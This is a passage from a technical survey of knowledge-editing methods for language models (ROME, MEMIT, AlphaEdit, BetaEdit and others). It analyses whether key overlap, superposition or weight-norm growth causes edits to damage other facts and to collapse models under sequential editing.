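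The comparison between model sizes also becomes less convincing. Partial overlaps are much smaller in GPT-J than in GPT-2 Large, but GPT-J's design would keep different tokens' keys free of shared context at any size. That leaves only the decline within the GPT-2 family as evidence for an effect of size. Hu and colleagues noticed that the same pairs stood out in models with different designs and training data, and took this as evidence of related knowledge. Shared endings would produce the same pattern, because "Croatia" is the last word of both names under any tokenizer.

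Layer 0 may still contain some superposition, but of tokens rather than facts. GPT-J's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and its keys have 16,384 entries, so the tokens' keys can't all be perpendicular to one another. This would produce many small overlaps between unrelated tokens, which would fall in the peak near zero rather than among the few large values that Hu and colleagues single out.

### One subject, one key

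Two facts about the same subject share the same key in every layer because the relation comes after the subject. Duan and colleagues blame this shared key for the damage that a second edit to a subject does to the first edit.

*MEMIT-Merge* (2025) studied the same conflict in batch editing, using the average distance between the keys in a batch. The distance is zero when every edit has the same subject, and edits succeeded less often as it shrank. The reason is visible in MEMIT's objective. If two edits have the same key k but different target value vectors v₁ and v₂, the memorization term is

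‖Ŵk − v₁‖² + ‖Ŵk − v₂‖²

and it is smallest when Ŵk is halfway between v₁ and v₂. The matrix then returns a mixture that may express neither fact. The remedy in *MEMIT-Merge* is to search for a single value vector that produces all the new answers for a subject.

Edits also damage facts that nobody meant to change. In *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 edits on Llama-3-8B and, after each one, checked two facts unrelated to the edit, one about the edited subject and one about something else. For an edit to the president of the United States, for example, the first might be the country's capital and the second the founder of Microsoft. Facts about the edited subject were clearly more vulnerable. The researchers argue that the usual protection, a covariance estimated from general text, is too coarse to preserve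 them.

Facts about the same subject can interfere with each other even in a model with unlimited dimensions, because they share a key whenever the editing method reads the key at a token before the relation.

### Models trained on known facts

Ordinary language models make the three causes hard to separate, because related subjects often have similar names and nobody knows everything a model has stored. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues avoided both problems in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (2025) by training small models on invented facts. They generated random graphs of 200 entities and 50 relations, and gave every entity and relation five single-token names. Each fact was a sequence of three tokens, one each for the subject, relation and object.

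One type of graph connected all entities with equal probability, and the other had a few highly connected hubs, as real knowledge does. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 6, 12 and 24 layers on 20 percent of the facts, counting every combination of names as a separate fact. The models got about 99 percent of all the facts right.

Each ROME edit changed the first layer and replaced a fact's object with a new entity. The researchers then tested other facts about the same subject and facts that applied the same relation to other subjects. They also measured how much the weight change pushed each group of facts.

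| Model | Same-subject facts kept | Same-relation facts kept | Push on same-subject facts | Push on same-relation facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform graph, 6 layers | 57% | 100.0% | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| Uniform graph, 12 layers | 40% | 99.8% | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Uniform graph, 24 layers | 36% | 99.1% | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Graph with hubs, 6 layers | 48% | 99.9% | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Graph with hubs, 12 layers | 25% | 99.9% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
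| Graph with hubs, 24 layers | 17% | 99.8% | 5.9 | 4.7 |

The edits did most of their damage to facts about the edited subject and almost none to facts that shared only the relation. Shared tokens can't explain damage to other subjects, since no two subjects have a token in common. A shortage of dimensions is also an unlikely cause. The models had to represent 1,250 names, and at the usual GPT-2 widths their keys would have at least 3,072 dimensions, enough for every name to have a direction perpendicular to all the others. The fault in ROME's released code doesn't explain the damage either. These prompts begin with a one-token subject, which produces disabling edits in GPT-2 XL, but a disabling edit would have destroyed facts about other subjects too.

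The measured pushes are harder to reconcile with the overlap explanation. A push is proportional to p, so dividing the last column by the one before it should give the average overlap between different subjects. The result ranges from 0.20 to 0.80. If these ratios are right, then in the 24-layer model with hubs, 80 percent of a full push destroyed almost no facts, while a full push destroyed about five in six. A threshold that sharp is possible, but Takahashi and colleagues don't say at which token they measured the push. If they included tokens other than the subject, the ratio is not the average overlap.

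The researchers also looked for properties that make an edit harmful. In the graphs with hubs, edits to subjects with more connections lowered the model's overall accuracy more, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.94. Much of this is probably because those subjects have more facts that can be damaged, if an edit mainly harms facts about its own subject. In the uniform graphs, where subjects differ less in how many facts they have, the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.33.

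Edits that moved the subject's vector further also tended to do more harm. The correlation was about 0.3 in the uniform graphs and 0.64 and 0.71 in the smaller hub models, but it vanished in the 24-layer hub model. This finding is about the size of the change rather than the overlap of keys.

Key overlap also can't explain which of a subject's facts an edit destroys, since they all have the same key. Takahashi and colleagues compared the destroyed facts with the surviving ones on three measures:

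- **Similarity to the edited relation.** The relations of the destroyed facts had vectors more similar to that of the edited relation in all six models. The gap was largest in the 24-layer uniform model (0.53 compared with 0.42) and smallest in the 24-layer hub model (0.54 compared with 0.51).
- **Crowding around the object.** The paper reports that destroyed facts had objects in denser regions, where a small shift can land on a different answer. The evidence is weak. The difference was clear only in the 24-layer hub model, and in the 6-layer uniform model it went the other way.
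- **Distortion.** Destroyed facts scored higher in all six models. But this measure divides the movement of the model's final vector by the movement of the subject's vector, so a fact whose answer has changed will tend to score high by definition.

The similarity of relations is the most informative of these results. The relations in a random graph have no meaning beyond the entities they connect, so their similarity is not evidence of shared meaning. It may come from facts that happen to coincide, or from how training arranged 50 relations in the available space.

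In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) built relatedness into the data. They arranged 2,048 entities in three different circular orders. In each order, eight relations linked an entity to its neighbors one to four steps away in either direction, making 24 relations in total. They then trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these links. The model's internal vectors for the entities formed a ring that matched the data.

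The relations constrain one another, because an entity's neighbor two steps away is the next neighbor of its next neighbor. The researchers could therefore test whether a model still combined facts correctly after an edit. Changing single facts with ROME distorted the vectors of many other entities, sometimes destroyed the ring, and made recall and reasoning worse. Nishi and colleagues call the distortion representation shattering. They found a similar effect in pretrained Llama and Mamba models for the days of the week, which those models also represent in a circle. They also found preliminary signs of it for countries and their cities.

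These results are consistent with overlap between related entities. Neighbors on a ring have similar vectors, so their keys probably overlap, and an edit to one should move the others. But the damage also grew with the distance along the ring between the old answer and the new one. Overlap can't explain this, because p is the same whether the edit moves an answer by one place or by a hundred. The effect of distance must come from the edit residual, which probably has to be longer to reach a more distant answer.

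Some of the distortion may also be a proper consequence of the edit. Changing an entity's next neighbor contradicts other facts about the circle, and a model that resolved the contradiction would have to move other entities. A more distant answer creates a larger contradiction. The damage to the separate circular orders is clearer evidence of spillover, since the edited fact implies nothing about them.

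### Related subjects and reworded names

Evidence that related meaning causes overlap in real models comes mainly from *Keys to Robust Edits*, which searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys that resemble those of CounterFact subjects. The search excluded passages that contained the subject's own token, so shared tokens are unlikely to explain the matches. Besides the match between Michael Jordan and a passage ending in "Kobe", the BMW Z3 matched a passage about the Toyota Celica, and the American football player Emmitt Smith matched a list of baseball pitchers. However, the racing driver Pasquale Di Sabatino matched the archbishop Giovanni Costanzio Caracciolo, and the two seem to have little in common except Italian names.

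The search shows that such matches exist, but not that they are common, because it kept only the closest few out of millions. Its scores are the inner products kᵀC⁻¹k′, which are not divided by kᵀC⁻¹k as overlap coefficients are, so a key can score highly against many subjects just because it is long. We therefore can't tell from Michael Jordan's score of about 3,900 what share of an edit to him would reach Kobe Bryant.

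A key depends heavily on the subject's wording, including the order of its tokens, even in the layers where editors work. Rewording a subject, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", or shuffling its tokens greatly lowers the similarity between keys, sometimes to the level of random keys. If keys represented only meaning, different names for the same thing should overlap most. A shared last token doesn't guarantee a large overlap in these layers either, since both names for Slovenia end in the same word.

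This sensitivity makes the model's own representations poor keys for editing. A good key is close to every wording of its subject and far from everything else, and these representations meet neither requirement. *Keys to Robust Edits* adds a small trained module that pulls different wordings of a subject toward a common key. With ROME on Llama-2-7B, the module raised the edit success rate on reworded subjects from 61 to 88 percent for wordings used in its training and from 63 to 76 percent for new ones. Locality fell slightly, from 96.1 to 94.6.

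Whitening may be part of the problem. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, compared raw keys in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Keys for the same fact phrased as a statement, a question or an instruction had an average cosine of 0.88 to 0.92, so phrasing hardly changed the raw key. But C⁻¹ stretches directions that are rare in ordinary text, and small differences in phrasing can lie along those directions. After several facts about one subject were edited together, rephrasing shifted the edit's effect on the output by 26.1 on average, while the new answer could withstand random shifts of only about 23.3. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the shift from rephrasing to 17.4.

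Liu and colleagues also found that the raw keys of different subjects had an average cosine of only 0.04. They conclude that the covariance is unnecessary because different subjects are already nearly perpendicular. But the average could hide a few strong overlaps, like the one between Jordan and Bryant. Randomly packed directions would have positive and negative cosines that average to zero, so a positive average more likely comes from a small component that all the keys share than from crowding.

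### Telling related meaning from lack of room

The evidence for shared capacity is mostly indirect. Some overlap is unavoidable in models that store facts about this many subjects, but no experiment has shown that crowding makes an edit spill over to unrelated facts.

In an ordinary model, researchers could first choose pairs of subjects in which shared tokens and related meaning vary independently. For example, the Hashemite Kingdom of Jordan shares its last token with Michael Jordan but is unrelated to him, while Kobe Bryant is related to him but shares no token. DeAndre Jordan, another basketball player, shares the last token and is related, and the Space Needle shares no token and is unrelated. The researchers would measure p for many such groups in the layers that editors change, then edit one subject in each group with the corrected version of ROME and record the damage to the others.

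That would separate spelling from meaning, but testing for lack of room requires training new models. The setup of Takahashi and colleagues suits this test because its names share no tokens and its facts are random. Researchers could raise the number of entities from 200 to tens of thousands while keeping the size of the keys fixed. If crowding matters, overlap between different subjects should rise above the level of random directions, and edits should start to damage facts about other subjects. To measure the effect of relatedness, researchers could train a second set of models on circular orders like those of Nishi and colleagues, with the same number of entities and facts. If edits left facts about other subjects intact in the crowded random graphs but damaged them in the circular ones, the cause of the spillover would be related meaning rather than superposition.

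## Why the same edits do more harm one after another than together

A simpler test of the overlap explanation, which requires no newly trained models, is to compare making the same edits to the same model in one batch with making them one after another. The starting weights, the facts and the overlaps between their keys are identical in both cases. If the amount of overlap alone determined the damage, both procedures would do about equal harm.

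In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 10,000 CounterFact facts. When they made the edits one at a time, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000, with sharp drops in edit success and in the model's accuracy at classifying sentiment. Batch editing still worked after 10,000. The same edits overlap equally either way, so the amount of overlap can't be the whole cause. But a batch solution handles overlap differently, so the contrast does not rule out overlap as an explanation.

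### How a joint solution handles overlap

Suppose two facts have whitened keys of length one with an overlap of p = 0.5, and each edit should move its own fact's output by 10 in the same direction. If ROME makes the edits one after the other, the first edit also moves the second fact's output by 5. The second edit then adds the remaining 5, which also moves the first fact's output 2.5 past its target. EMMET, the batch version of ROME, solves for both facts at once and reaches both targets.

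The table also includes a case where the second output should move by 10 in the opposite direction. The last column gives the norm of the total weight change in whitened coordinates.

| Targets | Procedure | Change in first output | Change in second output | Size of weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | One after another | 12.5 | 10 | 13.2 |
| 10 and 10 | Together | 10 | 10 | 11.5 |
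| 10 and −10 | One after another | 2.5 | −10 | 13.2 |
| 10 and −10 | Together | 10 | −10 | 20.0 |

Solving for the edits jointly removes the interference between them whether their targets agree or conflict, but it makes the weight change smaller only when the targets agree. When they conflict, the matrix has to change more to satisfy both. Batch editing therefore doesn't always limit weight growth, at least under an exact formula like EMMET's. MEMIT, by contrast, allows some error in the new facts, which can keep the change small.

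### Three treatments of past edits

Liu and colleagues compare three kinds of sequential editor. The first ignores past edits and protects only the keys of ordinary text. The second also protects the keys of all past edits. The third, their own batch-equivalent editor, makes the weights after every edit match the batch solution for all the facts so far.

Let Aₜ = λC + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜkₜᵀ, which combines ordinary keys with the keys of the first t edits. Let rₜ be the residual of edit t, ρ the greatest residual length, κ the greatest key length, and m the smallest eigenvalue of λC. Let α be a lower bound on the average strength of the keys in each direction.

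| Editor | Change made by edit t | Upper bound on growth of the weight norm after t edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores past edits | rₜkₜᵀ(λC + kₜkₜᵀ)⁻¹ | ρt / (2√m) |
| Protects past keys | rₜkₜᵀAₜ⁻¹ | (ρκ/α)(1 + log t) |
| Reproduces the batch solution | (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹ | ρκ/α |

The three bounds are linear, logarithmic and constant in the number of edits, t. For an editor without constraints from earlier edits, the limit on what each edit can add stays the same, so the total bound grows linearly. If an editor protects past keys, Aₜ grows with the number of edits, so edit t can add at most ρκ/(αt), and the sum of these limits grows like log t. For the batch solution, the t residuals together have length at most ρ√t and the t keys at most κ√t. The product of these limits is ρκt, and dividing by αt leaves the constant ρκ/α.

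The logarithmic and constant bounds rest on the strong assumption that the edited keys fill every direction in proportion to the number of edits. But t keys span at most t directions, and keys have 14,336 entries in Llama-3-8B and 16,384 in GPT-J, so 10,000 edits can't fill the space in either model. Without this assumption, a similar derivation gives a linear bound for the editor that protects past keys and a bound proportional to √t for the batch solution. The batch solution's bound still grows more slowly, but the theory no longer guarantees that its weights stop growing within 10,000 edits.

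The bounds also treat ρ and κ as fixed. Liu and colleagues concede that both can increase with the weights, so explosive growth shortly before a collapse doesn't contradict their theorem. But this also limits what the theorem can explain. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* found that new value vectors lengthen as the weights grow, so ρ and κ may change most during the collapse itself.

### Ten thousand single edits

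Liu and colleagues tested the three treatments on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They built versions of MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit for each treatment and made 10,000 edits, one at a time, from CounterFact and then from zsRE.

The results followed the order of the bounds. Editors that ignored past keys typically broke the models within a few hundred edits. Those that protected past keys lasted for thousands, but could still fail. With MEMIT, for example, the weight norm shot up at around 6,000 edits, just as sentiment accuracy and the editing scores fell sharply. The batch-equivalent editors remained stable to the end. Methods that trim each update after computing it, including several spectral ones, delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

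The table shows the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, using CounterFact edits.

| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 5,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 98.8 | 95.7 | 91.3 |
| Success on reworded prompts | 54.4 | 51.6 | 49.0 |
| Locality | 11.3 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| MMLU accuracy | 72.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| Sentiment accuracy | 83.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 |
| Weight norm, layer 4 | 170 | 193 | 212 |
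| Weight norm, layer 8 | 191 | 202 | 214 |

MMLU accuracy fell by only two points between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, which may be noise. All the accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests that each task had about 200 questions and a standard error of around three points.

The weights did keep growing. The norm of layer 4 rose by 25 percent, and those of layers 5 to 7 rose by 4 to 7 percent. Growth in layer 4 slowed from 7 to 3 units per thousand edits, which is consistent with an eventual ceiling but does not show that there is one. The 25 percent increase in layer 4 evidently did not harm general abilities, unlike the more than tenfold increase that Gupta and colleagues measured under ordinary MEMIT.

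Edit success also declined, and the protection may be partly responsible. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that a MEMIT update moves the output by a fraction E/(1 + E) of the residual, where E is kᵀ(λC)⁻¹k. For an editor that protects past keys, Aₜ₋₁ replaces λC. Each protected key makes this matrix larger, so E falls, and new edits whose keys resemble earlier ones stop further short of their targets.

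### What the locality scores mean

A locality score of 8.8 is less bad than it looks, because the unedited baseline is also low. Liu and colleagues define locality as the share of unrelated prompts for which the edited model's top answer is the original output. Taken literally, this definition would give an unedited model 100. Yet GRACE and SERAC, which store edits outside the original weights, score only 21.6 on Llama-3-8B. The "original output" is therefore probably the true answer recorded in the dataset, which these models often do not rank first.

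*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) used a similar top-answer test and also scored unedited models. Llama-3-8B scored 21.6 to 22.3, depending on the sample of facts, and Qwen3-4B scored 13.9 to 15.0. Neither paper gives a baseline for Qwen3-8B. If it starts at about 14, the batch-equivalent editor made the model lose more than a third of these answers, about half of them in the first 1,000 edits.

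The loss was smaller on the other three models. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8 on Llama-3-8B, 11.9 on GPT-J and 9.2 on GPT-2 XL. GRACE and SERAC scored 21.6 on Llama-3-8B, at least 12.0 on GPT-J and at least 10.2 on GPT-2 XL.

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* found that Llama-3-8B still confused related facts under the norm penalty. With the batch-equivalent editor, the same model kept nearly all the neighboring answers it had ranked first. The two studies scored neighbors differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that accounting for overlap protects related facts in a way that limiting the size of the weights does not.

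### More than one thing changes

Comparing the two editors does not isolate the effect of overlap, because they also compute their targets differently. The batch-equivalent editor takes every key and target value vector from the original model, while ordinary sequential editing searches for each new value vector on the model that earlier edits have already changed.

This difference may matter more than it appears to from the formulas. Sequential editors usually measure the residual on the current weights, so rₜ = vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ. Substituting this into the update that protects past keys gives exactly the batch-equivalent update. Sequential and batch editors would therefore produce the same weights if they used the same keys and targets, although Liu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. The gap between them would then come from the targets or from how the software does the calculation.

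Liu and colleagues show that their bounds are tight with an example that also illustrates the role of the targets. The matrix is a single number, and the key, the residual and λC are all 1 for every edit. An editor that ignores past edits adds ½ to the matrix each time, or 5,000 over 10,000 edits. One that protects past keys adds 1/(t + 1) at edit t, for a total of about 8.8. The batch solution adds just under 1 in all.

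All the keys in this example are identical, so they overlap completely. But the residual stays at 1 only if the target moves away after every edit. If the target were fixed at 1, even the editor that doesn't account for earlier edits would halve the remaining distance each time and never exceed 1. The linear growth therefore requires both overlapping keys and targets that keep moving away, as the lengthening value vectors do in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*.

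One experiment suggests that the targets are not the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues ran their editor on Qwen3-8B with MEMIT's usual procedure, in which a change to one layer alters the keys in the layers above. They computed the target value vectors on either the original model or the current one. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, success was 89.7 percent with targets from the original model and 93.8 percent with those from the current model. On zsRE, the figures were 88.8 and 98.3 percent. If this editor needed fixed targets to remain stable, it should have failed with targets from the current model. However, the comparison covers only one model and doesn't measure weight norms or general abilities.

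Rounding errors are another difference between sequential and batch editing. Liu and colleagues calculated the batch-equivalent solution in three ways that are identical in exact arithmetic. When they recomputed the weights from the original matrix at each step, success on Qwen3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits was 91.3 percent, the same as for true batch editing. When they updated both the weights and the inverse matrix step by step in 32-bit arithmetic, success was 81.2 percent. Rounding is unlikely to explain a collapse after a few hundred edits, but it could account for part of the gap after thousands.

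The match with batch editing shows that making edits in sequence is not harmful in itself, since 10,000 separate updates can leave a model where one joint update would have put it. Harm can also occur without a sequence. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) divided 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among ten participants, who each computed an update for their own share with AlphaEdit. After an existing merging method combined the ten updates, edit success was 79.7 percent and the neighborhood score was 60.2, compared with 97.1 percent and 64.4 when one editor handled all the facts.

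Sugawara and Okada trace both losses to a mismatch between the merging method and the editor. Each participant's update contains the inverse of a matrix built from that participant's keys alone. The merging method weights the updates to cancel these separate matrices and replace them with a single matrix for all the facts. With MEMIT the cancellation is exact, and the merged update equals the joint solution if every participant solves once and all the keys come from the same model. AlphaEdit's matrix has a different structure, so the same weights do not cancel it. Sugawara and Okada propose weights that fit AlphaEdit. These recover the joint solution exactly under the same conditions, and in practice they closed most of the gap in edit success. The experiment shows that separately computed updates can do harm when the merge fails to reproduce the joint solution, but it doesn't measure how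 much harm overlap does.

### Whether overlap makes the weights grow

Protecting past keys is a treatment for overlap, yet it also slows the growth of the weights. The two explanations may therefore describe stages of one process. To see the connection, write each update as δᵢbᵢᵀ, where δᵢ is the residual and bᵢ determines which inputs the update affects. The squared norm of the total change after n edits is

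‖Wₙ − W₀‖² = Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖²‖bᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ₗ (δᵢ·δₗ)(bᵢ·bₗ)

The first sum grows even if no two edits overlap. The second sum comes entirely from overlap, and is positive when edits that affect similar inputs also push the outputs in similar directions.

The conference version of the DeltaEdit paper, by Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, derives a similar expression for damage to an edited fact. It defines "superimposed noise" as the squared length of the change that all the edits make to the fact's output, minus the squared length of the change from the fact's own edit. For edit e, this equals

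Σ (kₑ·bᵢ)(δᵢ·δₗ)(bₗ·kₑ)

summed over all pairs i and l except i = l = e. The products δᵢ·δₗ appear in both formulas, so residuals that align can enlarge the weights and disturb edited facts at the same time. But making the residuals perpendicular wouldn't remove all the noise. The terms with i = l would remain, and they vanish only if the other edits do not affect kₑ.

Liu, Liu and Li offer a proof that overlap contributes to the growth of the weights. According to their theorem, protecting past keys makes the total weight change smaller than ignoring them does. They assume that no two updates conflict, meaning that (δᵢ·δₗ)(bᵢ·bₗ) is never negative. This assumption is doubtful because Hu and colleagues found overlap coefficients with a mean of zero, so many pairs of keys overlap negatively. When edits conflict, a joint solution can require larger weights, as the two-fact example shows.

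The experiments in *BetaEdit* are more persuasive than the theorem. Adding past keys to the protected set also makes each update smaller, so the benefit could come from smaller steps rather than from avoiding those particular keys. *BetaEdit* tests this by making 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with three alternatives: doubling MEMIT's constant λ, protecting the keys of randomly chosen facts instead of past edits, or setting the smaller entries of each update to zero. All three slowed the growth of the weights somewhat but notably reduced edit success. Protecting the actual past keys restrained the weights without that reduction, which suggests that overlap between the edits is one source of the growth.

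In another experiment, Liu, Liu and Li deliberately increased the overlap. They read the key at the last token of the prompt instead of at the end of the subject's name. That token is often a common word such as "is", so many edits had similar keys. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B on CounterFact. A model with an MMLU score of 10 has collapsed.

| Where the key is read | Past keys protected? | Edit success, 300 edits | MMLU, 300 edits | Edit success, 2,000 edits | MMLU, 2,000 edits |
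|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of subject | Yes | 96.8 | 60.1 | 95.6 | 59.8 |
| End of subject | No | 79.7 | 57.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| End of prompt | Yes | 54.7 | 49.5 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| End of prompt | No | 26.3 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

With the number of edits held constant, greater overlap did more damage to both the edited facts and general abilities. This is the most direct evidence that overlap can lead to collapse, but it doesn't separate the edits' overlap with one another from their overlap with ordinary language. A word like "is" appears throughout ordinary text, so these edits would interfere with ordinary language as well as with one another.

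### Leakage into ordinary text

AlphaEdit is meant to prevent interference with ordinary text by restricting each change to directions that ordinary keys don't use. Liu, Liu and Li point out that no such directions exist in practice, because the key covariance typically has full rank, meaning that ordinary text uses every direction at least slightly. Liu, Liu and colleagues report that in Llama-3-8B and GPT-J, the largest 1 percent of the ordinary keys' singular values make up more than 23 percent of the total, and the rest form a long tail near zero.

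AlphaEdit deals with this tail by treating values below a threshold, such as 0.02, as if they were zero. A change in those directions then alters the outputs for ordinary keys slightly, which Liu, Liu and Li call knowledge leakage and measure as

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖

where K₀ and V₀ are the ordinary keys and their original outputs. If each direction that the editor uses has an eigenvalue of at most 0.02, the leakage can be up to √0.02, or about 0.14, times the norm of Δ. This limit increases in proportion to the total weight change, so growing weights and overlap with ordinary text multiply each other's effects.

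Across 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept rising and often exceeded MEMIT's. This is probably because AlphaEdit omits MEMIT's penalty on changed outputs, which would be redundant if the null space were exact. The leakage would also explain why Gupta and colleagues found that the edited layers' outputs on Wikipedia text grew under AlphaEdit.

BetaEdit restores the penalty and removes the directions of past edits from the null space, which it recomputes every 1,000 edits. After 5,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, the full method had an edit success of 89.0 percent and an MMLU score of 59.0. Removing either the penalty or the null-space updates made the model collapse. GPT-J still kept at least 81 percent of its edits after 10,000 with either one removed, so the importance of each protection depends on the model.

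Even the full method did not protect related facts well. After 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B still scored 57.4 on MMLU, a test of general abilities, but its score on neighboring facts had fallen from 21.8 to 10.2. The experiments that restrained the norm showed the same pattern.

The results also depend on which facts are edited. With past keys protected, MEMIT's success rate on Llama-3-8B was 93.2 percent after 10,000 zsRE edits but zero after 10,000 CounterFact edits. The unedited model already gave the desired answer to 38 percent of the zsRE questions and to almost none of the CounterFact prompts. The zsRE edits therefore probably needed smaller residuals, which would reduce both weight growth and interference. Differences in how much the keys overlap could also contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the residuals.

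### When earlier edits help

Earlier edits can make later ones work better. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied editors that use the mean and variance of all gradients so far to rescale the gradients behind each update. They made 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 200 steps with two such editors, UltraEdit and RLEdit. Edits in the second half worked better when the researchers had already made the first half than when they skipped it. Without the rescaling, performance collapsed.

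Ma and colleagues attribute the benefit to better estimates, since each step supplies more gradients and makes the rescaling more accurate. They prove that if the distribution of gradients stabilizes as editing continues, the updates become nearly perpendicular and their norms remain bounded. Because the rescaling both reduces overlap and limits the size of the updates, we can't tell from its success which effect matters more.

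The benefit also seems to depend on how many edits are made in each step. When Liu and colleagues used RLEdit to edit the same model one fact at a time, its success on CounterFact fell from 88 percent after 300 edits to zero after 6,000. RLEdit lasted longer in the experiments of Ma and colleagues, which used steps of 100 edits. Steps of that size give it better estimates from each batch and let it solve for overlapping facts together, and either could explain the difference.

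## Whether the size or the direction of the weight change does the harm

Growing weights and overlapping keys are hard to tell apart in experiments because they act through the same product. If editing adds a matrix Δ to W, the output for a key kⱼ changes by exactly

(W + Δ)kⱼ − Wkⱼ = Δkⱼ

The original weights cancel, so the disturbance depends only on the change and the key. For a rank-one change Δ = δbᵀ, where δ is the edit residual and b determines which inputs the change affects, the length of the disturbance is

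‖Δkⱼ‖ = ‖δ‖ ‖b‖ ‖kⱼ‖ |cos θ|

Here θ is the angle between b and kⱼ. The product of the first two factors is the norm of the change, or its size. The cosine depends on the change's direction relative to the key.

Suppose keys have two entries and the key for Pike Place Market is (1, 0). One edit adds 10 to a weight that multiplies the second entry. This change has a norm of 10 but doesn't affect the market's output, because that entry is 0. Another edit adds 0.5 to a weight that multiplies the first entry. This change is twenty times smaller, but it moves the output by 0.5 and so does all the direct damage.

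Direction can matter much more than this in a real layer. In Llama-3-8B, a weight change aligned with a key of length one moves the output by the full norm of the change, but a randomly oriented change moves it by only about 1/√14,336, or 1/120, of the norm.

### How size can matter when the direction is nearly harmless

Few keys are exactly perpendicular to a weight change. If the market's key is (1, 0.01), the first edit moves its output by 0.1, which is probably harmless. But if later edits raise the norm of the change from 10 to 1,000 without changing its direction, the output moves by 10.

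If that is ten times the length of the rest of the residual stream, rescaling weakens the rest to about a tenth of its strength, as in the two-vector example of growing weights. The size of the weight change therefore matters in this case, whatever the output direction, but only if part of the change acts on the key.

Other words in the prompt provide a second indirect route. Even if the edit leaves the output for the market's key unchanged, it may lengthen the output for a common word nearby, and attention can carry that change to later tokens.

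In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu and colleagues measured how far such disturbances spread by recording activations at the edited layer for 1,000 factual prompts that were not among the edits. Under sequential MEMIT editing, the average activation moved away from its original position, and the shift grew sharply between 100 and 500 edits. When they rescaled each new value vector to a fixed length, the activations stayed close to where they began.

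### The directions a matrix stretches most

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* argues that the harm depends on whether edits disturb a few especially important directions. To find them, the researchers use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum:

W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. The matrix turns an input along vᵢ into an output along uᵢ and multiplies its length by the singular value σᵢ. The dominant singular directions are those with the largest singular values. The squared weight norm is the sum of the squared singular values, so it measures the total stretching but not its direction.

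The researchers first rebuilt the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3-8B from only their dominant components, using just enough of them to account for 5 percent of the sum of the singular values. The rebuilt model recovered about 63 percent of the original performance on four language tasks. This suggests that a small part of each matrix supports much of the model's general abilities, although guessing alone can score well above zero on some of these tasks.

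They then varied the direction of the weight change while keeping its size fixed. They divided the singular directions into ten groups, each with a tenth of the sum of the singular values, and added random changes of equal norm that affected only inputs along one group's directions. Changes to the top two groups sharply reduced performance, while changes to the bottom three had little or no effect. The results were similar when they grouped the output directions instead.

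This is good evidence that two changes of the same size can do very different amounts of harm, but it doesn't show why. The top groups contain fewer directions than the bottom ones, so a change of the same norm alters each direction more. Ordinary keys may also lie mostly along the dominant directions, which would make the result another case of overlap with ordinary text. To separate these possibilities, researchers could compare directions that the matrix stretches strongly but that are rare in text with directions that it stretches weakly but that are common in text.

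### Whether real edits damage those directions

To test actual edits as well as random changes, the researchers made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. Edit success and general abilities were stable at first, deteriorated quickly after round 10, and had almost entirely collapsed by round 20. Over the same period, the dominant singular directions rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to the original ones. AlphaEdit produced the same pattern more slowly, over 10,000 edits.

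The timing does not match perfectly. A second measure, which compares the dominant parts of the original and edited matrices as a whole, dropped sharply only after about round 15, when the model was already failing. The individual directions rotated more gradually, so their rotation may still have contributed to the early decline.

Growth alone can also make the dominant directions appear to rotate. Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, and an edit increases the second factor to 11. The second direction is now dominant, so the similarity between the old and new dominant parts is zero. But the matrix still stretches inputs along the first direction by 3, as it did before the edit. A low similarity score can therefore mean either that edits have damaged the original dominant directions or that the matrix now stretches other directions more.

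### Protecting the dominant directions

REVIVE, the method introduced in the same paper, intervenes on direction. It writes each proposed update as a combination of the products uᵢvⱼᵀ, with coefficients

αᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀΔvⱼ

It then sets a coefficient to zero if its input or output direction is protected. By default, the protected directions are the smallest set of dominant directions whose singular values add up to 10 percent of the total. The remaining update can't change how the matrix treats these directions.

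The table shows CounterFact results after 10,000 edits, made in batches of 100.

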